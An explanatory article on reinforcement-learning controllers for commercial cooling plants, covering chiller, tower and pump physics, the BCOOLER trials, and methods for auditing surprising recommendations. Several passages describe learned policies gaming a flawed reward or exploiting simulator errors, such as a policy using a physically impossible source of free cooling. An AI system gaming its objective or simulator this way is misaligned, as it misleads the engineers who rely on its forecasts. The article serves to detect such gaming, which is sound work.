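# Counterintuitive control policies learned by reinforcement learning in building heating and cooling, and how to audit them

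## How a cooling plant runs and what a learning controller changes

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to control a system by trying actions, receiving a score after each one, and shifting towards the actions that earn higher scores. Engineers have applied it to heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC), the equipment that keeps a building at a tolerable temperature and brings in fresh air. This equipment uses a great deal of energy, and most large plants run on hand-written rules.

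A controller trained this way sometimes runs a building in ways its engineers would not have. It may work the cooling towers harder, or cool a room at dawn when the room is already cool. Some of these strategies save energy for sound physical reasons that the rules did not account for. Others score well only because the score leaves out a drawback, the simulator is wrong, or a sensor misreads. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of the machinery. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-documented case, a controller called BCOOLER that DeepMind, Google and the HVAC company Trane tested on two large working cooling plants. One served a university campus, and the other served a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

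### From the room to the roof

Many large buildings use machines called chillers to cool water in a central plant, then pipe it to wherever the air needs cooling. Chiller systems serve 21% of the floor area in the model of US commercial buildings from NREL, a US national laboratory.

Heat enters a room from sunlight, people, lights, computers and outdoor air. An air handler, a box containing a fan and a coil of tubes, draws in the warm air and blows it across the coil. Chilled water at perhaps 44°F (7°C) runs through the tubes, picks up the heat and leaves ten or more degrees warmer. Energy Design Resources' *Chiller Plant Efficiency*, a Californian design brief from about 2001, points out that water suits this job because a pound of it holds about four times as much heat as a pound of air, in far less space. So far, only the air handler's fan and the pump that circulates the chilled water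 have used power.

The warmed water returns to the chiller's evaporator, where a refrigerant boils at low pressure and takes heat out of the water. A compressor squeezes the refrigerant vapour, which raises its temperature. In the condenser, the vapour turns back to liquid and gives its heat to a second stream of water, the condenser water. The compressor uses most of the chiller's energy. The chiller is usually the plant's largest energy consumer, though Energy Design Resources mentions extreme cases in which the pumps together use more.

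Condenser water typically enters the chiller at 80 to 85°F and leaves 10 to 20°F warmer, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *WaterSense at Work Section 6.4 Chilled Water Systems* (2012). Another pump sends it to a cooling tower, often on the roof, where it trickles down through moving air. Some of the water evaporates, which cools the rest. A fan in the tower moves the air and is the last component on the route that uses power.

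Evaporation in a cooling tower cannot cool water below the wet-bulb temperature, however fast the fan turns. This is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth with air blowing over it. It equals the ordinary air temperature when the air is saturated and drops below it as the air gets drier. A higher wet-bulb temperature also reduces the tower's capacity. According to Energy Design Resources, a tower that can reject 500 tons of heat at a wet-bulb temperature of 71°F can reject only about 340 tons at 78°F.

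In cooling, a ton is a rate of heat flow equal to 12,000 British thermal units an hour, or about 3.5 kilowatts. Engineers use tons to measure the load, which is the rate at which the plant must remove heat from the building. They express a chiller's efficiency either as kilowatts of electricity per ton of cooling, where lower is better, or as the coefficient of performance, the cooling delivered divided by the power consumed, where higher is better. A 500-ton chiller that just met California's 2001 standard of 0.58 kilowatts per ton would draw 290 kW to remove about 1,760 kW of heat, a coefficient of performance of roughly 6. The tower would have to reject about 2,050 kW, the heat from the building plus the compressor's electricity, which also ends up as heat.

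### Lift

How hard the compressor works depends on the lift, which is how far it must raise the temperature of the heat. Buildings' *What Is Chiller Lift*, a trade-press explainer, computes lift as the temperature of the water leaving the condenser minus that of the chilled water leaving the evaporator, so water at 85°F and 44°F gives a lift of 41°F. *Chiller Plant Efficiency Series Chiller Efficiency* (2026) defines it as the difference between the refrigerant's pressures in the condenser and evaporator. The definitions agree in substance because the pressure at which a refrigerant boils or condenses rises with its temperature.

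Thermodynamics sets a floor on the work. A perfect refrigerator that moves heat from absolute temperature $T_c$ up to $T_h$ needs

$$\frac{\text{work}}{\text{heat removed}} = \frac{T_h - T_c}{T_c}.$$

With the temperatures above, reducing the 41°F lift by one degree cuts the ideal work by 1/41, or 2.4%. Real chillers gain less. Energy Design Resources puts the improvement at 1 to 2% for each degree the entering condenser water falls below 85°F, and the North Carolina Department of Environmental Quality gives the same range. Heat exchangers account for part of the difference. For heat to flow, the refrigerant has to be colder than the chilled water and hotter than the condenser water. The compressor's lift is therefore larger than the gap between the two water temperatures, so one degree is a smaller share of it.

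An operator can reduce the lift by making the condenser water colder or the chilled water warmer. Colder condenser water takes more fan power at the tower. Warmer chilled water carries less cooling per gallon, so the pumps may have to move more of it, or the air handlers more air. The equipment also limits how far the lift can be reduced, since some chillers trip a low-oil-pressure alarm when the condenser water gets too cold. The *Chiller Plant Efficiency Series* article calls lowering the lift powerful but "dangerous if misunderstood".

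In cold weather, the tower alone can sometimes make water cold enough for the building, so the plant can switch the compressor off. This is called free cooling, although the pumps and tower fans still use electricity.

### Fans, pumps and the cube law

Slowing a fan or pump saves more than one might expect. Under ideal conditions the flow rises in proportion to the speed $N$ and the pressure rises with $N^2$. Power is flow times pressure, so

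$$P \propto N^3.$$

Under the cube law, a machine running at half speed needs an eighth of its full-speed power, and a fan running 10% faster needs 33% more. The last few degrees of cooling from a cooling tower therefore take more fan power per degree than the earlier ones.

The derivation assumes that pressure may fall freely as flow falls, and in a chilled water loop it usually may not. Each air handler has a valve that opens when its rooms need cooling, and the farthest one must still get enough water. Most plants therefore run their pumps to hold a constant pressure difference across the loop, as *Pump Efficiency Is About Operating Point, Not Speed* (2026) describes. Let $q$ be the flow as a fraction of full flow and $p$ the held pressure as a fraction of the pressure at full flow. Leaving out motor losses and changes in pump efficiency, the power relative to full power is

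$$q\,\bigl(p + (1-p)\,q^2\bigr).$$

When $p = 0$, this reduces to the cube law. When $p = 0.4$, half flow takes 27.5% of full power, more than twice the 12.5% given by the cube law. In *Variable Speed Drives* (1992), Norford made the corresponding point about supply fans that must hold a set pressure in a duct.

Published figures for real pumps are similar. *Variable Frequency Drive Evaluation Protocol* (Romberger, 2017) recommends a default curve for estimating savings from variable-speed pumps, which gives about 20% of full power at half flow. *Variable Speed Chilled Water Systems* (Hall, 2021) reports that the 2013 edition of ASHRAE 90.1, the energy standard of the American society of heating and cooling engineers, requires only that the controls on larger chilled water pumps reduce power to 30% at half flow. In the field, pumping systems often achieve as little as 40% of the ideal saving,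 according to *Are Your Variable Speed Pumping Applications Delivering the Predicted Savings?* (Gopalakrishnan, Brogan and colleagues). The paper lists minimum flows among the causes, because a chiller's evaporator needs a certain flow however little cooling the building needs, and a bypass pipe often supplies it. In the paper's laboratory tests, leaving a bypass valve half open raised pump power by 27% with no change in the useful flow.

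The remedy they describe is to lower the held pressure until at least one valve is almost fully open, which brings the pump back towards the cube law. The held pressure is therefore worth optimising in its own right, and checking a predicted pump saving with the plain cube law tends to overestimate the saving.

Romberger excludes tower fans from his protocol because changing their speed usually changes the condenser water temperature, and with it the chiller's energy use. Metering the fans alone therefore can't show whether a change saved energy overall. Energy Design Resources notes that running the tower fans at minimum speed may save a lot of fan energy but increase the chiller's energy use by more.

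### The hand-written rules

Operators control this equipment through setpoints. A setpoint is a target value, such as a water temperature or a pressure, that a piece of equipment uses its own feedback loop to track. A rule-based controller above these loops determines which machines run and what their setpoints are. The trade calls this controller the sequence of operations, and it runs in the building management system, the computer system that operates the plant.

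The right settings depend on each other and on the weather. Luo and colleagues plotted chiller power against load at one site for hours when the wet-bulb temperature was between 55 and 60°F. Two chillers used more energy than one at around 200 tons, but less at 800 tons. A simple rule could capture this, but the crossover point may shift when the condenser water gets colder, and the best condenser water temperature depends in turn on load, humidity and the number of towers running. Equipment performance also changes as scale and dirt build up on heat exchangers and are later cleaned off.

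Engineers sensibly write rules that are simple enough to check and safe across the whole operating range. Luo and colleagues call the rules for dividing work between chillers and towers "simple coarse rules", and in the data they show, the rule-based setpoint for condenser water stayed constant. A fixed setpoint can be a fair compromise over a year but still be wrong by several degrees on a particular afternoon, which leaves room for a learning controller to improve on it.

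### The same plant as a learning problem

Reinforcement learning describes the task in a few standard terms. The state is what the controller can observe at a given moment. An action is what it does next. The reward is the score that follows, and the policy is the rule, here a learned one, that maps states to actions. The planning horizon is how far ahead the controller counts rewards, and constraints are limits that it must respect whatever the reward. Put together, the problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that achieves

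$$\max_{\pi}\; E_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t\Bigr] \quad\text{subject to}\quad x \le a_t \le y,\qquad c(s_t,\dots,s_{T_c}) \le u.$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the horizon, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that can reduce the weight of later rewards. BCOOLER sets $\gamma$ to 1, so later rewards count in full. The first constraint bounds the action $a_t$, and the second bounds a function $c$ of future states, such as the highest water temperature over the next few minutes.

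For BCOOLER a step lasts five minutes. The state consists of 50 sensor readings and equipment statuses, which the developers selected from 176. The reward is the negative of the energy the chiller plant uses during the step, so the highest score goes to the lowest consumption. Comfort has no term in that reward. It enters through the constraints, of which there were 59 on actions and 24 on future observations. The action is a set of twelve settings, which at one of the sites were these:

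| Setting | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Water temperature setpoints of chillers 1, 2 and 3 (three actions) | 40–52°F each |
| Number of chillers running their compressors | 0–3 |
| Number of chillers in free cooling | 0–3 |
| Chilled water temperature in free cooling | 42–52°F |
| Number of cooling towers | 1–3 |
| Cooling tower water temperature | 40–100°F |
| Number of condenser water pumps | 1–3 |
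| Condenser water flow | 700–5,400 gallons per minute |
| Number of chilled water pumps | 1–3 |
| Chilled water pressure difference | 12.5–20 psi |

Even if each of the seven temperatures, flows and pressures is limited to four values, combining them with the five equipment counts gives about seven million possible settings to choose from every five minutes.

BCOOLER recommends settings to the management system, which runs its own safety checks on them and may alter them. The existing feedback loops then control the valves and motors. The learned model chose all the settings in the table except the number of chillers, which the developers handled with handwritten rules. A chiller could not switch on or off more than once in two hours, so choosing the number of chillers meant looking two hours ahead. The model looked only 15 minutes ahead, or three steps, so its predictions do not account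 for any effect on energy use after that.

### Simulator, log or live plant

A policy can learn the consequences of its actions in a simulator, where developers can try anything millions of times at almost no cost and with no risk to anyone's comfort. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) calls this "simulator omnipotence". However, the policy also learns the simulator's errors. Building a good simulator of an existing plant is also slow, and Luo and colleagues had none accurate enough to use.

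They had somewhat less than a year of logged data from the rule-based controller. The data covered only what that controller did, and it had kept many settings constant. No method can work out from such data what a different setting would have done. The early models predicted energy use fairly well from weather and load but made no use of the actions, so they were useless for choosing among actions.

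Learning on the live plant slowly supplies the missing variety. Five-minute steps yield 288 examples a day, and each experiment affects an occupied building. The developers ended up training only on BCOOLER's own data, although they had about ten times as much from the rule-based controller. They hypothesize that the settings in the older data moved together so closely that the model could not separate their effects. The developers added new data and retrained the model every day, so over weeks the system learned from the plant it controlled. Rawat's description of BCOOLER as trained offline, meaning on stored data, is therefore accurate for any single training run but not for the whole process.

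### How BCOOLER picks an action

The learned part consists of ten neural networks with the same design but different random starting points. Each network takes the 50 observations and one candidate set of twelve settings, and predicts the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each of the 24 constrained readings will reach. The forecast is the average of the ten predictions, and their standard deviation is used as a measure of uncertainty.

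At each step the program generates up to about 100,000 candidates that satisfy the limits on actions, most of them close to the current settings. It runs them all through the networks and rejects any whose forecast plus one standard deviation breaks a limit. Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45°F, and a candidate's forecast peak is 44.6°F with a standard deviation of 0.6°F. The sum is 45.2°F, so the program rejects the candidate even though the forecast itself is within the limit.

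The program scores the remaining candidates by predicted power, again adding the spread as a penalty, and usually chooses the lowest score. If one candidate has a predicted power of 400 kW with a spread of 5 and another has 396 kW with a spread of 15, their scores are 405 and 411, so the program chooses the first. About one time in twenty, the program explores instead. It subtracts the spread, which gives 395 and 381, and draws at random with the odds favouring low scores. This makes the uncertain candidate more likely to be chosen, so that the plant produces data about it. If no candidate meets the constraints, the hand-written rules again control the plant.

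The margin helps when the networks disagree, but ten networks trained on the same readings can also agree and all be wrong, for example if none of the data came from conditions like the present ones. Luo and colleagues promise that the plant will respect the limits on future readings only if the prediction model is correct. In the two trials, BCOOLER used about 9% and 13% less energy than the plant did under the rules, in part by making the cooling towers work harder. At each step, it sent the building a list of settings without explaining them.

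## What makes a recommendation counterintuitive, and what can lie behind it

A recommendation is counterintuitive if it differs from what someone expected. How much the difference matters depends on where the expectation came from. In building control, the expectation usually comes from the programmed rule, the operator's habits, the engineering literature or physical law. Only a conflict with physical law shows that something is wrong.

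### Where the expectation comes from

Disagreement with the programmed rule is the least alarming kind of counterintuitive recommendation, because a controller that always agreed with the rule could not improve on it. BCOOLER's use of colder tower water is an example. Luo and colleagues regularly compared BCOOLER's decisions with those of the rule-based controller. Several times they found a problem in BCOOLER's own constraints, which had blocked settings that the rules used and BCOOLER would otherwise have chosen. The developers and Trane then relaxed those constraints.

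A recommendation can also be counterintuitive because it goes against operators' habits, which are a looser standard. Hahn, Heiler and colleagues (2022), in *The Information Gap in Occupant-Centric Building Operations*, interviewed ten building operators in southern Germany and concluded that daily work still relies largely on rules of thumb and individual experience. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe how BCOOLER's predecessor went against such habits in Google's data centres. Operators learned from it to spread the cooling load across more equipment rather than less, and they were surprised when it used winter weather to make colder water than normal. Neither practice conflicts with thermodynamics, but spreading the load isn't always right, because the best number of chillers depends on the size of the load.

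The engineering literature carries more weight. ASHRAE's *Addendum x to Guideline 36-2018* (2021), for example, publishes control sequences for chilled water plants that came out of a research project. But published advice has to suit many plants, and a particular plant may be an exception. Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando (2026), in *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control*, trained policies on small simulated plants for an office in Brisbane. In one plant, they tried two common "reset" rules, which raise the chilled water temperature to improve the chiller's efficiency. Each extra degree Celsius improved it by about 3%, but the cooling coil needed more water, and pump power rose roughly with the cube of the flow. Above about 8°C, the pump reached full speed and the air handler's fan had to work harder too. The learned policy lowered the water temperature as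 the load rose, and the best setpoint fell from about 7.75°C at low load to 5.6°C at high load.

Over the test week, the policy used 5,596 kWh, a fixed setpoint 5,606, and the two reset rules 5,609 and 5,639. The largest gap is about 0.8%, and two ways of running the same model differed by 0.6%, so the ranking is weak evidence. The mechanism is more informative because it shows how generally sound advice can fail in a plant with a small coil or a pump that uses a lot of power.

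When a recommended setpoint appears to conflict with physical law, the conflict is normally in the forecast that comes with it. For example, a cooling tower cannot supply 60°F water when the wet-bulb temperature is 70°F, so if a program sets the target at 60°F, any forecast saving that depends on reaching it is false. Some neural models of buildings forecast a warmer room after more cooling. *Modularized Neural Network Incorporating Physical Priors for Smart Building Control* (2024) measures this error by switching a model's cooling input to maximum and then to zero. Such violations show that something is wrong, but not where. The model may be wrong, a sensor may be wrong (Luo and colleagues found physically implausible readings in their data), or the person checking may have overlooked a source of cooling.

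### Five explanations and what each predicts

When a policy recommends something odd and the program forecasts a saving, the action may exploit real physics that the rules neglect. If it does not, the general literature on reinforcement learning suggests other explanations. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes programs that exploit a flawed objective from those that exploit a flawed training environment. For a building, these are reward misspecification and simulator exploitation. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) separately lists observation bugs, which here means sensor error. It also describes policies that never discover good behaviour, a possibility that is easy to overlook when looking for a clever explanation.

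Three checks help to tell the explanations apart. An engineer can measure the saving on the real plant with the same meter the reward uses, comparing hours with similar weather and load. They can repeat the measurement with metering that also covers equipment the reward leaves out. They can also run the policy in a second, independently built simulator to see whether the saving depends on the details of the original.

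| Explanation | Reward's own meter, real plant | Wider energy meter | Second simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real physics | Saving appears | Saving remains | Saving appears if the simulator includes the mechanism |
| Reward misspecification | Saving appears | Saving shrinks or reverses if the omitted cost is energy | Saving appears if the simulator uses the same reward |
| Simulator exploitation | Little or no saving | Little or no saving | Saving disappears unless both simulators share the error |
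| Sensor error | False saving if the power meter misreads; possibly a real saving if a temperature sensor does | Separate power meters expose a faulty power meter, but not a faulty thermometer | The recommendation may lose its purpose when the simulator uses true temperatures |
| Failure to learn | Policy does no better than a good rule, or worse | Same | Same, and in the original simulator too |

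BCOOLER needs a meter that covers more than the chiller plant because its reward counted only the plant's energy and left out the air handlers' fans. If warmer chilled water saved 20 kW in the plant but made those fans draw 25 kW more, the reward would improve while the building used 5 kW more. A trial in a few rooms also needs a wide metering boundary, because neighbouring rooms can supply some of the cooling. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) states the general problem in its title. Energy meters can't show whether a room is stuffy or a compressor is worn, so an audit also needs thermometers, humidity sensors and a count of how often the machines start.

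A policy can fail in a second simulator without having exploited a flaw in the first. *Building2Building* (2026) notes that policies trained in one environment often fail in others, and the policy may have learned to control the pumps and chillers of a different building. A fairer test is to adjust the second simulator to match the original equipment and try only the particular change there, such as condenser water two degrees colder, rather than the whole policy. Agreement between the simulators can also mislead, for instance if both use the same mistaken curve for the chiller's efficiency.

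Some exploits are easy to expose without a second simulator. Whenever a model in the Brisbane study contained a physically impossible source of free cooling, the policy soon used it. Zhao and colleagues caught these errors by also reporting how much of the required cooling each controller failed to deliver and the highest supply temperature.

They also give two good examples of failure to learn. In one, electricity was cheap from 11:00 to 16:00 and six times as expensive for the next five hours. The policy correctly learned to cool the building at midday and let it warm up later, but it did so less strongly than a hand-tuned rule that held 22°C in the cheap period and 25°C in the expensive one. Relative to a constant 24°C, the rule cut the cost by 12.0% and the policy cut it by 5.6%.

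In the other case, the policy controlled a tank of chilled water, and part of the bill depended on the single hour of highest power in the week. The policy beat both rules on total cost. But its peak was 275 kW, barely below the 279 kW of a plant with no tank, while one of the rules kept the peak to 209 kW. After 100,000 training steps, the policy had not learned to connect its earlier decisions with that one hour. An engineer who saw it run the tank oddly before the peak might look for a subtle reason and not find one.

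Comparing the policy with a well-tuned rule in the original simulator helps to distinguish a policy that failed to learn from one that exploits the simulator, because the exploiting policy should win there by a suspiciously large margin. It is also easy to train again in a simulator from a different random start. In the tank example, the second run saved 4.0% instead of 7.8%, so a good part of the first policy's behaviour may have been due to luck.

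### When two explanations hold at once

Whether a fault counts as a flawed reward or a flawed simulator depends partly on how researchers fix it. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which the hiders won by running away forever across an unbounded field. The researchers fixed the environment by adding walls and the reward by adding a penalty for leaving the area, so the fault could be classed as either.

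The explanations can also account for different parts of one forecast. Suppose a program predicts a saving of 40 kW. The chiller plant's meter shows a saving of 25 kW, and a meter that also covers the air handlers shows a saving of only 10 kW. If the meters are accurate and the comparison is fair, 15 kW of the forecast was model error, another 15 kW was offset by extra power use outside the plant that the reward left out, and 10 kW was real. It is more useful to estimate how many of the predicted kilowatts each explanation accounts for than to call the whole recommendation "real" or "an artefact".

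### Whether an expert's surprise counts against a policy

A tempting argument runs: experts are surprised, so the policy is probably wrong. Written out in full, it needs four premises.

1. The recommendation surprises the experts.
2. Wrong recommendations usually surprise them.
3. Sound recommendations seldom do.
4. Wrong recommendations are common enough to begin with.

The first premise is usually easy to establish, though it helps to ask whether the recommendation contradicts a habit or a law of physics. The second premise is plausible for large errors, such as cooling that has no source, but less so for small ones, such as a slightly inaccurate fan curve.

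The third is the doubtful one. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein conclude in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and how much chance the person has had to learn its regularities. A cooling plant is fairly predictable, but its operators have more chance to learn some things about it than others. They hear quickly when a room is too hot. The operators Hahn and colleagues interviewed valued conversations with occupants above the building's data, which they used mainly to find faults. But if the rules have held the condenser water at one setpoint for years, nobody has seen how a different setpoint would affect electricity use. The same gap hampered BCOOLER's early models. So when a recommendation surprises an operator, that is probably better evidence that it would cause trouble with comfort or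 machinery than that its predicted energy saving is false.

Nobody has a good figure for the fourth premise, how often recommendations are wrong. Luo and colleagues observe that most work on reinforcement learning for HVAC has stayed in simulation, where exploiting a simulator error can look the same as a real saving. The figure also has to be measured on the recommendations a program selects. A program that searches 100,000 candidates for the lowest forecast tends to pick ones whose forecasts are too optimistic, so the share of wrong recommendations may be higher than the model's average accuracy suggests.

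An invented example shows how the premises combine. Call a recommendation an artefact if its apparent benefit comes from a fault in the reward, simulator or sensors, and suppose that every other recommendation is sound. Let 20% of recommendations be artefacts, and suppose that 90% of artefacts surprise experts and 30% of sound recommendations do. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 200 are artefacts, of which 180 are surprising. Of the 800 sound ones, 240 are surprising. A surprising recommendation is then an artefact with probability 180/420, or 43%. In general, if $b$ is the share of artefacts, $h$ the share of artefacts that surprise and $f$ the share of sound recommendations that surprise,

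$$P(\text{artefact}\mid\text{surprise}) = \frac{bh}{bh + (1-b)f}.$$

Changing one number at a time gives the following results:

| Change to the example | Probability that a surprising recommendation is an artefact |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| 5% of recommendations are artefacts | 14% |
| 40% of recommendations are artefacts | 67% |
| 50% of artefacts surprise experts | 29% |
| All artefacts surprise experts | 45% |
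| 10% of sound recommendations surprise experts | 69% |
| 60% of sound recommendations surprise experts | 27% |

With the other numbers fixed, a surprising recommendation is probably wrong only if more than 25% of all recommendations are artefacts, or if fewer than 22.5% of sound ones surprise the experts. Even if every artefact surprised the experts, only 45% of surprising recommendations would be artefacts. It helps more if the experts are rarely surprised by sound recommendations, perhaps because they have watched the plant run at many different settings.

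Checking recommendations against physical law is the extreme case. Suppose 30% of artefacts visibly violate a physical law, and mistakes in the checking make 1% of sound recommendations appear to do so. A recommendation that appears to violate a physical law then has an 88% probability of being an artefact, even though the check misses most artefacts.

In the original example, the probability that a recommendation is unsound rises from 20% to 43% if it is surprising, which is a good reason to investigate it but not to reject it outright. Rejecting all 420 surprising recommendations would discard 240 sound ones, which may account for much of the available saving because a recommendation close to the existing rule changes little.

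An unsurprising recommendation can also be wrong. In the example, 20 of the 580 unsurprising recommendations (about 3%) are artefacts, and a team that investigates only the surprising ones will miss them all. Experts and simulators can share a mistake, such as applying the plain cube law to a pump that has to hold a set pressure.

Familiar behaviour is sometimes very good. In another of the Brisbane plants, the policy settled on roughly standard practice, keeping the condenser water about 4°C above the wet-bulb temperature and starting the second chiller at a load of about 720 kW. A separate calculation justified confidence in the policy. Zhao and colleagues searched the possible settings hour by hour and arrived at 11,871 kWh for the week, compared with the policy's 11,865 kWh.

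## Strategies that look wasteful and do save energy

A sound strategy can look wasteful because one machine uses more electricity while the saving appears in another. An operator watching a cooling tower sees its fans speed up, but may not see that the chiller's power falls by more than the fans' power rises. The extra use and the saving can also be hours apart, as when a plant cools a room at dawn to save electricity in the afternoon.

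### Colder water from the cooling towers

The best-documented trade-off between machines is in how BCOOLER set the temperature of the condenser water. The hand-written rules kept the setpoint constant, while BCOOLER chose lower setpoints on average. This took more power at the cooling towers but reduced the work the chillers had to do. To check whether the plant used less power overall, Luo and colleagues selected a few moments when the wet-bulb temperature, the load, the number of chillers running and the temperature of the water going to the building were all similar. Among these, the plant used less total power when the setpoint was lower.

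This is a correlation over a few data points. BCOOLER also chose the pump flows and most of the other settings, so some of the saving may have come from those. A calculation helps to show whether colder water could plausibly explain the saving, and how far a plant can lower the water temperature.

Suppose a chiller draws 500 kW, and each 1°F drop in condenser water temperature cuts that by 1.5%. The tower fans draw 30 kW at 70% of full speed. Fan power rises with the cube of speed, so they would draw 54 kW at 85% and 87 kW at full speed. Suppose also that raising the fans to 85% cools the water by 4°F, and that raising them from there to full speed cools it by only another 2°F, because water gets harder to cool as it approaches the wet-bulb temperature.

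| Fan speed | Tower fans | Chiller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30 kW | 500 kW | 530 kW |
| 85% | 54 kW | 470 kW | 524 kW |
| 100% | 87 kW | 456 kW | 543 kW |

Raising the fan speed from 70% to 85% adds about 24 kW at the fans and saves 30 kW at the chiller. Going from 85% to full speed adds about 34 kW and saves only about 14 kW, so the plant uses more power than it did at 70%. Total power is lowest at the speed where a small increase in fan power saves the same amount of chiller power. A smooth curve through the three totals puts that speed at about 81%, but the plant would use only about 1 kW less there than at 85%. Any speed from about 72% to 90% keeps total power within 1% of the minimum.

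ASHRAE's *Supervisory Control Strategies and Optimization*, a chapter of the society's engineering handbook, describes the same flat minimum and advises erring towards too high a fan speed. Because the minimum is flat, a controller can get most of the saving without a very accurate model, and an auditor should not attach much importance to whether a policy sets 71°F or 72°F.

The 1.5% figure matters more. ASHE's *Chilled Water Plant Optimization* (2022), a guide for hospital engineers, uses it as a rule of thumb. ASHRAE gives a typical range of 1 to 3% per degree. According to the trade publication FacilitiesNet, every 5°F improves efficiency by 10 to 13% in centrifugal chillers with variable-speed drives, but by only about 5% in constant-speed chillers. The table below repeats the calculation across ASHRAE's range.

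| Chiller saving per °F | Fans from 70% to 85% | Fans from 85% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Plant uses 4 kW more | Plant uses 24 kW more |
| 1.5% | 6 kW less | 20 kW more |
| 2% | 16 kW less | 15 kW more |
| 3% | 36 kW less | 7 kW more |

Going to 85% breaks even at about 1.2% per degree. The same recommendation would waste energy with a constant-speed chiller near the bottom of the range.

The size of the fans matters too. ASHRAE gives 10 as a typical ratio of chiller power to tower fan power at design capacity, but in the example the ratio is only about 6. If the fans drew 50 kW at full speed instead of 87 kW, raising their speed to 85% would save 16 kW overall, and going from there to full speed would lose only 5 kW.

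### When colder water stops paying

The load on the plant can reverse the answer. Schwedler (1998), in *Chiller-Tower Interaction*, paired a 1,000-ton chiller with various cooling towers and used the manufacturers' own selection programs to predict the power of both. He compared fans at full speed with fans at half speed, which cuts their power to about a seventh. These are his figures for one tower in the climate of Long Beach, California, with the outdoor air getting cooler and drier as the load falls:

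| Load | Full fan speed: chiller + fans | Half fan speed: chiller + fans |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 544 + 64 = 608 kW | 639 + 9 = 648 kW |
| 80% | 389 + 64 = 453 kW | 444 + 9 = 453 kW |
| 50% | 230 + 64 = 294 kW | 252 + 9 = 261 kW |
| 30% | 146 + 64 = 210 kW | 157 + 9 = 166 kW |

Full fan speed saves 40 kW at full load, makes no difference at 80% load and wastes 33 kW at half load. At full speed the fans draw 64 kW at any load, but colder water saves less chiller power as the load falls. The chiller figures imply a saving of about 1.4 to 1.7% per degree, close to the assumption above. For an oversized tower in Kansas City with 96 kW of fans, half speed was better at every load.

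In every row, the chiller uses less power when the fans run at full speed. Anyone who judged these plants by the chiller alone would therefore always choose full speed and think slowing the fans was wasteful.

BCOOLER saved the largest percentage in cool weather and at low loads. This is compatible with Schwedler's results, because he did not test fan speeds below half. On a cool day with a light load, a tower can hold a fixed setpoint with its fans barely turning, and running them a little faster takes very little extra power. With the fans of the first example, going from 40% to 50% speed adds about 5 kW, while going from 90% to 100% adds about 24 kW. If the chiller draws 250 kW that day, making the water about 1.4°F colder saves enough chiller power to offset the 5 kW. Running the fans faster than a fixed setpoint requires can therefore save energy even when running them at full speed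 would waste it.

Another reason for the pattern, Luo and colleagues suggest, is that a controller has fewer options when the plant is close to its maximum capacity. The two explanations could both be true, and the trial was not designed to distinguish between them.

### More machines, each doing less

Switching on an extra machine when the running ones can cope also looks wasteful. For tower fans it usually saves energy. If one fan draws 40 kW at full speed, two of them at half speed move the same amount of air and draw 5 kW each, or 10 kW in all. In general, when $n$ equal fans share a fixed airflow, each runs at $1/n$ of the speed and the total power is proportional to

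$$n \times \frac{1}{n^3} = \frac{1}{n^2}.$$

ASHRAE therefore recommends running every tower cell that has a variable-speed fan, with all the fans at the same speed, under all conditions. Its one reservation is that a tower may spray water unevenly if too little flows through each cell.

A similar argument applies to the many towers with two-speed fans. Let the low speed be a fraction $x$ of the high speed. Switching on an idle fan at low speed adds $x^3$ of a fan's full power, while raising a running fan from low to high adds $1 - x^3$. Switching on the idle fan uses less power if $x$ is below 79%, where $x^3$ is less than one half, and adds more air if $x$ is above 50%. The low speed is usually between a half and three-quarters of the high speed, so operators should run every fan at low speed before switching any to high.

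Chillers are most efficient at partial load, typically 40 to 80% of design load for centrifugal chillers, according to ASHRAE. A lightly loaded chiller is inefficient because some of its losses hardly depend on load. Near full load, its heat exchangers must pass more heat through the same surface, which requires larger temperature differences, so the compressor must provide more lift.

A simple formula shows where a second chiller starts to help. Suppose a chiller carrying a load $L$ draws $a + bL + cL^2$, where $a$ stands for the fixed losses and $c$ for the growing penalty at high load. Two such chillers sharing the load equally draw $2a + bL + cL^2/2$. They use less than one chiller when

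$$L > \sqrt{\frac{2a}{c}}.$$

With invented but realistic values of 54 kW for $a$, 0.3 kW per ton for $b$ and 0.0003 kW per ton squared for $c$, the crossover comes at 600 tons:

| Load | One chiller | Two chillers |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tons | 126 kW | 174 kW |
| 600 tons | 342 kW | 342 kW |
| 800 tons | 486 kW | 444 kW |

The data from BCOOLER's plant follow this pattern. One chiller used less power than two at about 200 tons, and two used less than one at 800 tons. However, those measurements cover only the chillers. In many plants, each chiller has its own condenser water and chilled water pumps, which start with it. If the extra pumps drew more than 42 kW, they would cancel the saving at 800 tons in the example. ASHRAE reports that the pumps usually do cancel the saving in such plants, and that these plants should wait until the running chillers reach capacity before starting another.

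When the pumps are not tied to particular chillers, however, the best time to start another chiller is usually before the running ones reach full load. BCOOLER could choose the number of pumps separately from the number of chillers, so starting a chiller early may well have saved energy, but the chiller measurements alone are not enough to confirm this.

BCOOLER's developers learned from HVAC experts that running too many chillers at low load wastes energy. They confirmed this in the plant's data and used hand-written rules to choose how many to run, so BCOOLER didn't discover the pattern either. The crossover is a good example of a staging decision that looks wasteful and isn't, but it doesn't show that a policy can find such decisions for itself.

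### Cold water in winter at Google

The cold water that surprised operators at Google's data centres in winter may have saved energy in the same way as BCOOLER's. Gamble and Gao (2018) quote one operator, Dan Fuenffinger, who did not specify whether he meant condenser water or the water that cools the servers' air. If he meant condenser water, the low wet-bulb temperature in winter let the towers make it much colder for little extra fan power, which reduced the chillers' lift. If he meant the water that cools the air, the plant may have been using free cooling.

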